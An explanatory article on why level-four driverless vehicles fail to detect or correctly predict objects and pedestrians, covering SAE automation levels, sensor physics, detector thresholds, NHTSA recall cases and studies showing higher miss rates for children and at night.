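# Object recognition failures and unpredictable pedestrians in driverless level-four vehicles

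## What is a level-four driverless vehicle, and what does it do instead of handing over to a person?

A level-four driverless vehicle drives itself within set conditions and deals with its own failures, without relying on a person to take over. Robotaxis are the most familiar example, and they carry passengers in a growing number of American and Chinese cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive the vehicle the automated driving system. Unlike a car with ordinary driver assistance, a robotaxi has no driver to take over in a difficult situation, so it usually brings itself to a stop.

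"Level four" comes from a six-step scale that SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, has maintained since 2014. The current edition is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Level 0 means no automation, and level 5 means the system can drive in any conditions a human could. The most useful way to distinguish the levels in between is by who has to act when the system fails.

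### Who acts when the system fails

At level two the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver supervises it continuously and intervenes when necessary. If the software fails to register a cyclist, it may give no warning, and the driver is supposed to see the cyclist and brake without one.

At level three, the software does all the driving under defined conditions, and the person can stop watching the road. That person is still the human fallback, who must take over when the system fails. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the fallback must respond in good time to a request to intervene, notice certain vehicle failures even without a request, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe state.

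At level four those duties disappear. SAE describes the level as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Because nobody has to retake control, the vehicle can do without a steering wheel and pedals, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). Tesla has built such a car, the two-seat Cybercab, which opened to the public in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

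Two diagrams in the previous edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) show the difference between level three and level four. In the level-three diagram, a fault occurs and the person takes over. If the person does not, the system uses a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. In the level-four diagram, the fault is more serious, a complete power failure, but the system still brings the vehicle to a safe state by itself. To do this, the vehicle needs backup power for its brakes, steering and at least some of its computing.

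SAE's levels don't measure how well a system drives. SAE states that its document is not a safety standard, and it defines each role by what the design expects of the person or system, not by what they actually do. A driver who neglects the road while using a driver-assistance feature is still the driver. By the same logic, a robotaxi that fails to detect a pedestrian is still a level-four vehicle. Minimum standards of driving have to come from another source, usually a government. China's mandatory standard for levels three and four takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

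The level also applies to the feature in use, not to the car. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* describes Cybercabs operating at level four as robotaxis inside a zone with fixed boundaries, and at level two in high-speed tests with a test driver at the wheel. A crash report that gives only the car's model is therefore not enough to determine who was responsible for driving it.

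### The operating domain and the minimal risk condition

The "set conditions" of level four are called the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. They are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is approved to drive itself. Geography is the most visible condition. On 1 September 2026, Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest American fleet, covered more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix but only about 130 in Dallas, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). An operating domain can also restrict road type and speed. Webtekno describes Tesla's robotaxi service as low-speed and kept off motorways.

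A vehicle with no faults can still have to abandon a trip because fog has come down or the only open road leads out of the approved area. SAE calls the response "fallback". Under the definition that Standardland reproduces, fallback follows either a breach of the operating domain's limits or a failure that affects the system's ability to drive. At level four, the automated driving system performs the fallback to reach a minimal risk condition.

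*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) repeats an earlier SAE definition of a minimal risk condition as one to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. For a robotaxi, this is a stable, stopped state that the vehicle must reach by itself. It may pull over to the kerb, turn into a car park or, if the fault is severe, stop where it is.

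How safe that state has to be is less clear than the name suggests, and a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) treats the term as ambiguous. "Minimal" is relative to what the vehicle can still do. A car parked at the kerb and a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic might both count, though they pose very different risks to the people around them. A worker elsewhere may advise a vehicle that is in difficulty. This is known as remote assistance, and the industry body AVSC (2026) calls it an important operational function at levels four and five.

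A more basic limitation is that fallback begins only when the system registers a fault or recognizes that it has reached a limit. If the sensors and computers are working but the software has not detected a pedestrian, nothing triggers the fallback and the vehicle drives on as normal.

### From sensors to a decision

Driverless vehicles use up to three main types of sensor, and each measures something different.

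A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. Only a camera can detect the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. A single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from the apparent size of objects, their position in the image, or a comparison of several views.

Lidar measures distance by sending out a pulse of laser light and timing the echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. The unit repeats this many times a second in different directions to build a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the vehicle in three dimensions, without their colours.

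Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also measures speed. A moving object shifts the frequency of the echo by about 2vf/c, where f is the radar's frequency, v is the speed at which the object approaches or recedes, and c is the speed of light. A person walking straight towards a typical 77-gigahertz automotive radar at 1.4 metres per second shifts the echo by about 720 hertz, but someone walking straight across its line of sight produces almost no shift. Radar works well in darkness, rain and fog, but its picture is much coarser than a camera's or a lidar's.

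Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, combine all three types. Tesla's robotaxis rely on eight cameras.

The software turns these measurements into a decision in four stages. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. She is 3 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 1.4 metres per second, so she will enter the path after about 2.1 seconds. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach her after 2.7 seconds.

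Perception, the first stage of the software, converts the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a class and, where possible, a speed. For example, if part of the camera image resembles a person and a cluster of lidar points lies in the same direction at 30 metres, the software combines the two into one entry for a pedestrian, with a position and a degree of confidence.

A single snapshot may show where the pedestrian is, but not reliably where she is going. The software works that out by tracking, which links detections of the same object over time. After a tenth of a second, her recorded position has moved 14 centimetres towards the road, little more than measurement noise. After half a second it has moved 70 centimetres, enough for a usable estimate of her speed and direction.

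The prediction software then estimates where she may be over the next few seconds. It normally produces a set of possible paths, such as continuing across, stopping at the edge of the lane or turning back, and gives each a probability. These paths depend on whether the software has classified her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a lamp post.

The planner acts last, choosing the vehicle's own path and speed. By now the car has covered 5.6 metres and has 24.4 left. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a firm but not violent rate, it stops in 15.4 metres, 9 metres short of her. If the planner starts to brake a second and a half later, the car needs about 8 metres per second squared to stop before it reaches her, which is close to the limit of what tyres can deliver on a dry road. On a wet road it would probably hit her. Much of the danger in the failures described below comes from delays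 like this.

Some developers do not build the chain as four separate programs. Tesla trains a large neural network to go from camera images to driving commands with fewer fixed steps in between, and other companies have merged some of the stages. These systems still have to work out the same things, but investigators can find it hard to establish where in a merged network an error arose.

### Four ways to get the pedestrian wrong

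The same example separates four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

- Missed detection: the woman is on the road but absent from the list of objects. Tracking, prediction and the planner have nothing to work on, and the car does not slow down for her.
- Misclassification: the list has an object in the right place but of the wrong class. If the software has labelled her a post, it will expect her to stay where she is.
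- Wrong prediction: the list correctly shows a pedestrian, with the right position and speed, but the software gives too little weight to the path she actually takes. It expects her to wait at the edge of the lane, and she walks on.
- Wrong response: the detection, the class and the prediction are all correct, and the planner still chooses badly. It brakes too late, or it swerves into a space that it should have left free.

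A case can involve more than one kind of failure. A misclassification often causes a wrong prediction, and different failures may look the same on the road because the car brakes late or not at all. The distinction matters for the repair, since better sensors may fix a missed detection but do little if the planner already received the right information.

### Who runs these vehicles at the end of 2026

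Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The Bloomberg estimates that Herger relayed are consistent with the first number, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and smaller fleets in ten other metropolitan areas. These cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which also reports Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

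Tesla's fleet is harder to count. The company runs cars without a safety driver, a person on board to watch the system and take control, in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Texas keeps a public register of vehicles authorised to run driverless. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* reported that the register listed 1,556 Teslas on 25 November, of which 822 were Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys. A day later Tesla added 285 more Cybercabs. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that this brought the number of Cybercabs to 1,107, but that riders had logged only 518 of them on the road.

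Registration permits a vehicle to operate, but Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) notes that the register does not show the city, the number of rides or whether a safety person is present. Waymo's entries call for the same caution, because Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 1,321 registered Waymo vehicles in Texas on 17 November, whereas the Bloomberg estimates for Waymo's four Texan cities total roughly 500 in early September. Growth over those eleven weeks may explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

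Tesla's mileage is also much lower than Waymo's. It reported 3.1 million miles without a safety driver between 22 January and 18 October. In early December it claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

Zoox, which uses a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel, is smaller still. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. A software recall in December 2025 covered 332 of its vehicles, which gives a rough idea of its size at the time. In China the main operators are Baidu (through Apollo Go), Pony.ai and WeRide. Each reported a fleet of around a thousand robotaxis or more by about the start of 2026, and the fleets have probably grown since.

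Some robotaxi services still use safety drivers. Tesla puts one in every car of its San Francisco Bay Area service, so it leaves that region out of its driverless mileage. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) attributes this to a legal requirement, but the obstacle must lie in Tesla's own permissions, since Waymo carries passengers in San Francisco with the driver's seat empty. Waymo also starts with people at the wheel when it enters a new city. It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, and El Español expects the first cars there to have drivers, who will map the streets before Waymo tries to operate without them.

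## Why does the vehicle fail to recognise an object in its path?

Robotaxis have hit things that a human driver would have noticed. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after 22 reports about Waymo's cars, 17 of them about collisions, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* lists gates, chains and parked vehicles among the objects the cars hit. A month later, NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

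The vehicle may miss an object that a person can easily see because of a failure at any of several points between the sensors and the planner. The sensors may return too weak a signal. The detector, the perception program that picks objects out of the sensor data, may have no class for the object or may give it too low a score. The vehicle may also give more weight to another sensor or the map than to the one correct measurement.

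### The limits of each sensor

A camera's resolution determines how much detail the software receives about a distant object. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view has 32 pixels per degree, so a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away is about 9 pixels wide in the image. A chain one centimetre thick is less than one pixel thick at 30 metres, so its colour blends with the background. Low sun can wash out part of the image, and at night sensor noise hides faint detail.

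Lidar measures shape directly, but only where its pulses land. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 10 centimetres apart at a range of 30 metres. A horizontal chain can hang between them, or catch the edge of a pulse and return a faint echo. Matt black surfaces also return little light, while glass and still water can deflect a pulse away from the sensor.

Smoke and fog weaken a lidar pulse in both directions. The fraction that survives is e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α measures how much light the smoke or fog removes per metre. In smoke that removes about a tenth of the light per metre (α = 0.1), under 2 percent survives the round trip to an object 20 metres away, and about 0.03 percent survives at 40 metres. Smoke also reflects some of the light back to the sensor, and these echoes can resemble a solid surface close to the car.

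Radio waves pass through smoke far better than light does, but a 77-gigahertz radar with an antenna 10 centimetres wide can only tell objects apart if they are about 2 degrees apart, or roughly 2 metres at a range of 50 metres. A person beside a parked van may therefore appear as part of the van. Stationary objects are also hard to pick out because their echoes have the same frequency shift as those from drain covers, signs and bridges. Some developers give such echoes little weight, since a car that braked for every drain cover would be unusable, but this makes radar less useful for detecting a pole or a closed gate.

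### Detectors and their list of classes

Most detectors are neural networks that developers train to recognise a fixed list of object classes. People draw boxes around the cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other listed objects in a large set of images or lidar scans. The network then outputs boxes, with a score for each class, and the training program adjusts the network to bring its boxes closer to the human ones.

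During training, anything that labellers have not drawn a box around counts as background. If 200 of the training images contain a chain across a driveway and nobody has labelled the chains, the program lowers the network's score each time it proposes a box there, which in effect trains the detector to ignore chains. Adding a class for chains helps, as does a catch-all class for unusual obstacles, but labellers can only fill the catch-all class with obstacles they have come across.

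Listed objects can also be too rare in the training data. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so 50 overturned lorries among 10 million labelled vehicles have almost no influence on the result. Developers can show the network those 50 more often, but it may then fit those lorries and still fail to recognise others. Examples of unusual combinations are even harder to collect. In 2023, Waymo's cars hit a pickup that was being towed backwards and diagonally, a rare arrangement of two common vehicles.

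### Confidence thresholds and needless braking

The detector gives each candidate object a score between 0 and 1 and keeps only those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer objects but reports more that aren't there.

In principle the best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the object is real, M the cost of hitting it and B the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

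p > B / (B + M).

If hitting the object is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability of hitting it reaches about 1 percent. For a pedestrian the ratio is much larger, so the car should brake at a much lower probability.

Such a low threshold is hard to use because a detector's score is not a true probability and can be badly wrong on images unlike those it was trained on. False alarms also add up quickly. At ten frames per second, the software processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that places a false object in the car's path once in 100,000 frames would make the car brake unnecessarily about every three hours.

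Needless braking can itself injure people. NHTSA investigated Zoox vehicles that braked suddenly and unexpectedly, which led to rear-end collisions. It counted four crashes and three injuries and closed the case with a Zoox recall, according to its *PE24015 Close Resume*.

A common compromise is to require detections in several frames before the car brakes hard. This removes most momentary false alarms but delays the braking. Five frames take half a second, and in the earlier example of the woman stepping off the kerb, that extra delay would use up more than half of the car's 9-metre margin.

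### Misses that repeat

Using several frames seems to reduce the risk of missing an object, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find her in the next. How much the risk falls depends on whether misses in different frames are independent.

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10 percent of frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the same object in five consecutive frames would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if 1 percent of objects are of a kind that the detector misses in every frame, that chance is about one in 100, a thousand times higher.

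A test that only counts missed frames cannot distinguish between these two detectors. If the second one never finds 1 percent of objects and misses the other 99 percent in 9.1 percent of frames, its average miss rate is also 10 percent. The difference appears only when the tester follows each object from its first frame to its last and counts how many the detector never finds.

A detector that misses an object in one frame tends to miss it in the next because consecutive frames are so alike. A tenth of a second later, the light, viewing angle and background have barely changed, and the training data still lacks the object's class. More frames help little with such objects until something changes, and in a moving car, that change is often that the car has come very close to the object.

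### When the sensors and the map disagree

Combining measurements from two sensors, known as sensor fusion, helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10 percent of objects independently, a car that reacts when either detects an object misses 1 percent, but it also brakes for false alarms from both. A car that reacts only when both detect an object avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses 19 percent of real objects.

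Most systems weigh the evidence instead of applying either rule. Say there is a 1 percent chance, before any measurement, that something is standing on a particular patch of road. The lidar detects 90 percent of real objects and reports a false one on 1 percent of empty patches. A lidar detection alone raises the probability to 48 percent. Now add a camera with the same error rates that has found nothing. By Bayes' rule the probability becomes

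(0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 8 percent,

and the software may well discard the object.

That is a reasonable result only if the camera is working normally. With low sun in the lens, it might miss 80 percent of real objects, so an empty camera result would be weak evidence and the correct probability would be 42 percent. Fusion therefore depends on a good estimate of how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Smoke makes this harder because it degrades the camera and lidar together, so two empty results may have the same cause.

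Recognition also depends on when the software combines the sensor data. If each sensor has its own detector and the software merges only the lists of detected objects, it can miss an object that leaves a faint trace in every sensor, because the object falls below each detector's threshold. Merging the measurements earlier preserves those traces but requires a larger network whose errors are harder to explain. A car with only cameras avoids conflicts between sensor types, but it has no lidar or radar to correct the cameras' errors.

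Many robotaxis also carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and road edges, which the software compares with the live measurements. The map works as well at night as by day, and it marks kerbs that a lidar might barely register. But it can contain errors from the start, and it does not show changes made after the survey, such as a gate closed or a chain strung up an hour later. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain how it limits the effect of gates, signs and other traffic control devices that people move after the mapping.

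### What the recall filings show

Six safety recalls illustrate these mechanisms. In a safety recall, a manufacturer formally reports and repairs a safety defect. Makers of ordinary cars use the recall notice to tell owners to bring their vehicles in. Robotaxi companies own their fleets and repair them mostly by software update, so their notices serve a different purpose. Waymo (2024) described its first recall as a way to inform the public of an update it had already begun to install.

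The manufacturers write these reports themselves, on a form that NHTSA publishes. In all five Waymo and Zoox reports below, the company left the cause field blank or marked it as not reported. The defect descriptions usually give enough detail to place each defect among the four kinds of failure, but seldom enough to explain why the software behaved as it did.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle approached a fire that was hidden by smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The software missed the hazard at least at first, although the late braking suggests that it eventually detected something. Zoox improved the existing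 smoke detection with a software update. Until the update was ready, it strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires.

Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but rarity does little to excuse a failure at a fire. Earlier that month, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had told developers in a letter published by the agency that emergency scenes are not extreme "edge cases" and that the inability to detect and respond to them is a "functional insufficiency". According to NHTSA's announcement of the letter, the agency had by then documented several driverless vehicles that drove straight into active emergency scenes.

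**The utility pole.** On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software had given the pole a "low damage score".
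- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such a score is useful because a car should not swerve into the next lane to avoid a plastic bag. Here the software detected a solid pole but treated it as harmless, which is a misclassification even if the error lay in the score and not in a label such as "pole" or "bag".

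The map alone could have prevented the collision. If it had included a hard road edge in front of the pole, the planner would have kept clear regardless of the score. Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard edges to the map. It described the mapping work as making the map meet its own specifications near poles, which implies that the map of that alley had not met them.

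Waymo cars' collisions with chains and gates are the largest group of collisions and the least well explained. NHTSA cited seven in its May 2024 information request, the earliest from December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency of nine more. Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed them to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. That wording covers missed detections, misclassifications and wrong responses, and the cause may differ between collisions.

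A vehicle could plausibly fail to detect a chain, which is thin enough for both a camera and a lidar to miss. Detection failure is a less convincing explanation for gates, many of which are large and solid. The vehicle may instead have difficulty distinguishing a closed gate from an open one, or from a fence beside the road.

Waymo wrote that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before the investigation began. On 7 November 2024, it released the software that completed the repair, and every car had it by 26 December. The recall followed in May 2025.

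In two further cases, the software detected the object but got its motion wrong. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight along a central turning lane. The pickup's steered wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car approaching from behind struck it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup.

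In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Waymo did not give the calculation, but a likely explanation is that its software assumed, as prediction software commonly does, that a vehicle travels in the direction its wheels allow. This is nearly always true. But if a vehicle were towed at 10 metres per second while angled 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the software would predict that it would move 3.4 metres sideways in one second, about the width of a lane. The software would therefore predict a clear lane one second later, when the pickup would still be in it.

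The second collision is an example of the repeated miss. Both cars ran the same software and met the same arrangement, so the second had no independent chance of responding correctly. Waymo released a software update nine days later, but NHTSA was still asking in its June 2024 letter how the system handles normally stationary things that its sensors detect as moving, such as objects on a trailer.

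Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, had a similar failure in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. An articulated city bus, with two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. Both sections were in view at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. Within a few seconds the bus slowed, and the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph.

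Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* adds that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front, which it could no longer detect, rather than to the actual movement of the rear, which was directly ahead and already slowing.

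The prediction was wrong partly because the software used a more detailed model of the bus. A cruder program that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would probably have braked in time. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January and had corrected it in all its cars two days after the crash. NHTSA registered the case as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. Cruise's cars had covered more than a million driverless miles by then and encountered such buses every day with no other collision of this type, so long experience with an object does not guarantee that the software can handle it in every arrangement.

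On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, and Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio for weeks, according to The Washington Times (2026).

According to Waymo, the vehicle responded wrongly. The measurement was also incomplete, because a camera or lidar can detect little about the depth of flat water. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a puddle, but when the water may be deep enough to float a car, the decision rule above favours stopping even if that probability is low.

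The interim remedy did not change that behaviour. Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads where and when flooding is likely. In May, NHTSA (2026) listed the final remedy as still under development.

### How far the remedies went

The six repairs differ widely in speed and scope.

| Case | Kind of failure | What the remedy changed | Vehicles | First incident to fleet-wide remedy |
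|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | Missed detection | Software | 105 | 25 days |
| Utility pole (Waymo) | Misclassification | Software and map | 672 | 16 days |
| Chains and gates (Waymo) | Unclear: detection or response | Software | 1,212 | About two years |
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | Wrong prediction | Software | 444 | 32 days |
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | Wrong prediction | Software | 300 | 2 days |
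| Flooded lane (Waymo) | Wrong response | Operating domain and map (interim) | 3,791 | Same day (interim) |

The quickest permanent repair fixed a problem with one narrow arrangement of vehicles, for which engineers could write and test a specific correction. Chains and gates are a broad category of objects, and Waymo needed several software releases to address them.

In every filing, the company estimated that 100 percent of the listed vehicles had the defect. A flaw in shared software is present in every car that runs it, unlike a human driver's blind spot, which is largely personal. Shared software also makes repair easier, as Cruise argued, because one update can improve the whole fleet.

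It is harder to tell whether an update has worked. Waymo wrote that its November 2024 release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting chains and gates, but gave no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while the company was still installing that release, and the filing does not specify which software version the car was running.

Sixteen collisions in two years is about two every three months. If the software had not improved, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of going four and a half months without a collision, so a check for improvement would need roughly that much data. A growing fleet would shorten that period because more cars would encounter more gates.

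NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 and cited the pole recall and the chains-and-gates recall among its reasons, according to The Star. By then it had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The low injury count is reassuring about severity but is weaker evidence about detection, because a car that fails to detect a chain at walking pace could fail in the same way at a higher speed.

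### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Class-free obstacle detection looks for anything solid instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. In a simple lidar version, the software estimates the road surface, discards the points that lie on it and groups the rest into clusters. Any cluster above a certain height in the car's path counts as an obstacle, whatever it is, so a wooden pole would easily qualify.

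The method works less well for the other objects in the filings. A chain may return too few points to form a cluster, and floodwater is flat, so it can be mistaken for road. Smoke, by contrast, can form a large cluster with nothing solid in it. Exhaust steam, wet leaves and plastic bags also produce clusters, and a developer who filters them out must again judge which objects are harmless, as Waymo appears to have done with its damage score.

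An occupancy grid applies the same idea to the space around the car. The software divides that space into small cells and keeps a running probability that each is occupied. It usually stores this as log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), because it can then add new evidence to the old:

L(new) = L(old) + ln(q/(1 − q)),

where q is the probability of occupancy that the latest measurement alone would suggest. Suppose an echo from a cell gives q = 0.7, a pulse that passes through gives q = 0.4, and the cell starts at 50 percent. Three echoes raise it to 93 percent. But if one pulse strikes a chain and four pass above or below it through the same cell, the probability falls to 32 percent and the chain disappears from the grid. The sum also treats every measurement as independent, so repeated errors can make the software confident of a wrong answer.

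Newer occupancy networks estimate the occupied cells directly from camera images, and some also estimate how fast the contents of each cell are moving. This could help with both of the wrong predictions above. If the cells containing a pickup are moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second, the software has evidence of its motion that does not depend on which way the pickup is facing. The measured speed of a slowing bus's rear could help in the same way, if the planner prioritises it over a prediction about the hidden front.

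Large pretrained models offer another way to recognise rare objects. Developers train them on huge collections of images and text before adapting them to driving, so the models have some information about objects that seldom appear in driving data. A developer can search the fleet's recordings for "chain across a driveway" without first building a chain detector, then label the results and train the smaller onboard network on them. Running a large model in the car is harder because processing time matters. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels 1.1 metres during every extra tenth of a second. If the camera image is washed out, the large model also receives the same degraded image as the old detector.

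Such models may be more useful for interpreting a scene than for finding objects. Waymo announced two more recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and over officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Better obstacle detection alone would not fix either problem.

Benchmark gains for any of these methods need careful reading. Researchers often score an occupancy method by intersection over union, which is the volume that the method and the correct answer both mark as occupied, divided by the volume that either marks. If each cell is 40 centimetres on a side, a chain across a four-metre driveway fills about 10 cells and a city bus about 1,400. When a score pools all the cells, a method can improve it by outlining buses more accurately while still missing every chain.

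A more relevant test is to count encounters with each type of object and record how many objects the system fails to detect in time to stop. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than one chain in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Few fleets will meet that many chains soon, so developers have to rely partly on test tracks and simulation, where the results depend on how accurately they reproduce a thin, dull object in poor light.

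## Which pedestrians and objects are missed most often?

In published tests, detectors miss children far more often than adults, and they miss people of all ages more often at night. They also do worse with people seen from the side and people whose legs are out of view. There is almost no published evidence on some other groups, including people lying on the road.

Robotaxi operators publish few detection rates. Most of the evidence comes from detectors that researchers run on stored camera images, or from track tests of automatic emergency brakes in ordinary cars. A robotaxi with lidar and radar may do much better than both, so the results are a better guide to which people are hard to detect than to how often a robotaxi misses them.

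### Children and distant pedestrians

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight camera-only research detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labelled the pedestrians as adults or children, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. A detection counted if the detector's box and the labelled box had an intersection over union above 50 percent.

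On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9 percent of the children and 23.8 percent of the adults. All eight did worse with children, but their miss rates varied widely. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 5.2 percent of adults and 26.1 percent of children. PRNet, a detector designed specifically for pedestrians, missed 44.7 percent of adults and 61.3 percent of children.

These miss rates are per image. A car has many chances to detect a child as it approaches, but as explained earlier, those chances are far from independent.

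Size probably explains much of the gap. With the earlier example's camera, at 32 pixels per degree, an adult 1.75 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall from 64 metres away. A child 1.1 metres tall must be within 40 metres to appear as tall. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, so it is unclear whether children would still be harder to detect at equal size.

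The researchers also repeated the test with only a fifth of the adults, and the gap barely changed, so the result does not depend on the mix of people in the test images. A shortage of children in the training images could still explain the gap, because both tests used the same detectors.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Brandao (2019) found detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, compared with about 1.8 times in the later test. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* itself and the 2026 study of mobility aids below examined other characteristics, so they neither confirm nor correct the figures for children.

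Distance makes people of any age harder to detect. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) tested seven research detectors on people with and without mobility aids. It measured average precision, which combines the detection rate with the share of detections that are correct. YOLOX, one of the two best detectors overall, scored 49.9 percent on medium-sized figures but 14.8 percent on figures that covered no more than 32 by 32 pixels.

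### Darkness, rain and fog

Li and colleagues also compared their eight detectors by light and weather:

| Condition | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| No rain | 17.9% | 39.2% |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% |

The detectors missed adults twice as often at night as by day. The night figure for children is less certain because the night images contained only about 70 of them. By day the detectors missed about 17 percent of men and the same share of women, but at night they missed 33.2 percent of men and 36.6 percent of women. The study did not establish why women were missed more often at night.

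The evidence on rain is more limited, with only 277 rainy images. The detectors' miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests the images included about 20 children. For adults, nearly all of the increase in misses came from the four detectors designed for pedestrians. The four general detectors missed adults at about the same rate in rain as in dry weather, so a single figure for the effect of rain would be misleading.

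The four image collections contained too few images with fog or snow to test either condition. Even in a larger collection, fog would hide many of the features people need to label a pedestrian's age. Some of the evidence on fog comes from crashes. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes involving Tesla's supervised driver-assistance software, according to OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026). The agency suspects the software may not detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view, and may not warn the driver in time. The investigation does not cover Tesla's robotaxis.

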